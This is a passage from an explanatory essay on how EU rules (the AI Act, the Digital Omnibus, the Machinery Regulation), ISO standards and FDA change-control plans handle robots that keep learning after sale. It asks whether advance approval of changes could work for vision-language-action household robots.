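
The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the law, whenever somebody modifies it substantially. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment. Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The grasping robot that kept practising on rubber erasers because it was good at them was a mild case of this. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, to be acceptable. This allows some risk to remain, as van Lier and colleagues do in their ethical argument, but sets no numerical limit.

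These articles no longer apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Both sections cover products that already have their own safety laws. Products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk rules directly. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, lawmakers write AI requirements into the product's own law instead. The Omnibus's stated reason for the move, quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, was to simplify the rules for machines that contain AI.

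The Omnibus also postponed the remaining high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), systems already in service by then fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly. For a product that keeps learning, this raises the same difficulty as Article 43(4), because someone has to decide when gradual learning amounts to a significant change in design.

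Machinery has its own EU regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer must have an outside body assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine evolves as its manufacturer intends. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, record data on its safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct the machine at any time. A later change counts as a substantial modification only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, so under this law too, manufacturers benefit from describing changes beforehand.

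The outside assessment covers only functions that ensure safety. If a VLA folds the towels while a conventional laser scanner and a fixed program stop the arm near people, the VLA may not need the assessment. This gives manufacturers a legal reason to use Simplex-style designs. The wording also leaves it open to dispute whether the assessment covers a network that learned in the factory and has not changed since.

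Trade unions and others who speak for workers may find this too little. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* imagines a forklift whose AI brake doesn't recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and keeps no record of why. The article objects that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on matters such as training data and quality management, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. The objection is sound about training data, but the regulation's record-keeping requirement should help with the forklift, at least if the brake counts as self-evolving.

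The household robot may not count as machinery, because the regulation excludes household appliances already covered by EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so it would be excluded if the authorities treat it as a household appliance. Radio equipment stayed in Section A, so the AI Act's high-risk rules could still apply to such a robot from August 2028 if its AI performs a safety function and the product needs an outside assessment.

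### Standards for robots that can fall over

Laws of this kind leave most technical detail to standards. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was updated in 2025. It has one part for the robot and another for the finished workplace, and it now limits how hard a robot may press or strike a person working beside it. Such limits suit a learning robot because a tester can measure force and pressure without knowing anything about the policy. But the standard is for industry, where a company can assess the workplace before anyone switches the robot on. Homes get no such assessment, and their layout changes when people move the furniture.

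The usual emergency stop can be dangerous on a humanoid, a problem that older standards didn't have to cover. It cuts the power, and a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that have to balance actively, but a working group was still drafting it in 2025, when humanoids were already on the market.

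### Approving changes in advance

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve a car's software before release. It steps in when something goes wrong, as it did with Waymo. Many medical devices, by contrast, need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, and until recently a significant change could mean applying again. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device.

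Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, such a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A plan for a program that finds fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. Using the program to look for tumours would require a new application because that is a new use.

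The plan and Article 43(4) both assume that a regulator can approve a range of changes and a test for whether the system stays within it. This works for the X-ray program because the program does one thing, and specialists can agree on the right answer for each test image. If it misses a fracture, a doctor may still catch the mistake before the patient goes home.

### Could this work for a vision-language-action model?

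Supporters of advance approval can argue that a regulator needn't list everything a robot might do if it limits the effects. Nobody could write such a list for a VLA, since it accepts any instruction and any scene. The approved range might let the robot learn any chore, as long as it moves no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people, presses with no more than a set force, and never picks up a knife. A verified controller would enforce the speed and force limits, whatever the policy had learned. Some of the robot's planning can also be checked. Billard and colleagues point out that plans written by language models need verifying, and that logic-based planning already has good methods for this. For example, a program could reject a plan that begins with lighting the stove when the only person in the kitchen is a toddler.

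Sceptics can answer that much of the harm a household robot could do, such as by pouring bleach instead of juice, has nothing to do with speed or force. The ban on knives relies on a vision system to recognise a knife, and retraining could weaken that system if it shares weights with the policy. A test on fixed scenes, like the FDA's fixed images, covers only the mistakes that somebody thought of.

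Waymo's August release strengthens the sceptics' case. It changed how the taxis behaved beside school buses, through a feature that nobody had modified. A plan written that summer might well have listed the change as "improve predictions of what other road users will do", and a regulator would have had little reason to object. Waymo's engineers needed weeks of road data to trace the behaviour to that change, even though a taxi's software handles far fewer tasks than a VLA.

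Advance approval therefore seems workable for limits that a separate, verified controller can enforce, and for robots with a short list of jobs. A towel-folding robot could learn new folds every night if such a controller limited its force. But a description of a planned change is not enough to justify approval when safety depends on the robot understanding what it sees, as when it hands the grandmother her pills. The manufacturer would have to test each new version on that task, release it in stages, and keep the old version ready to restore.
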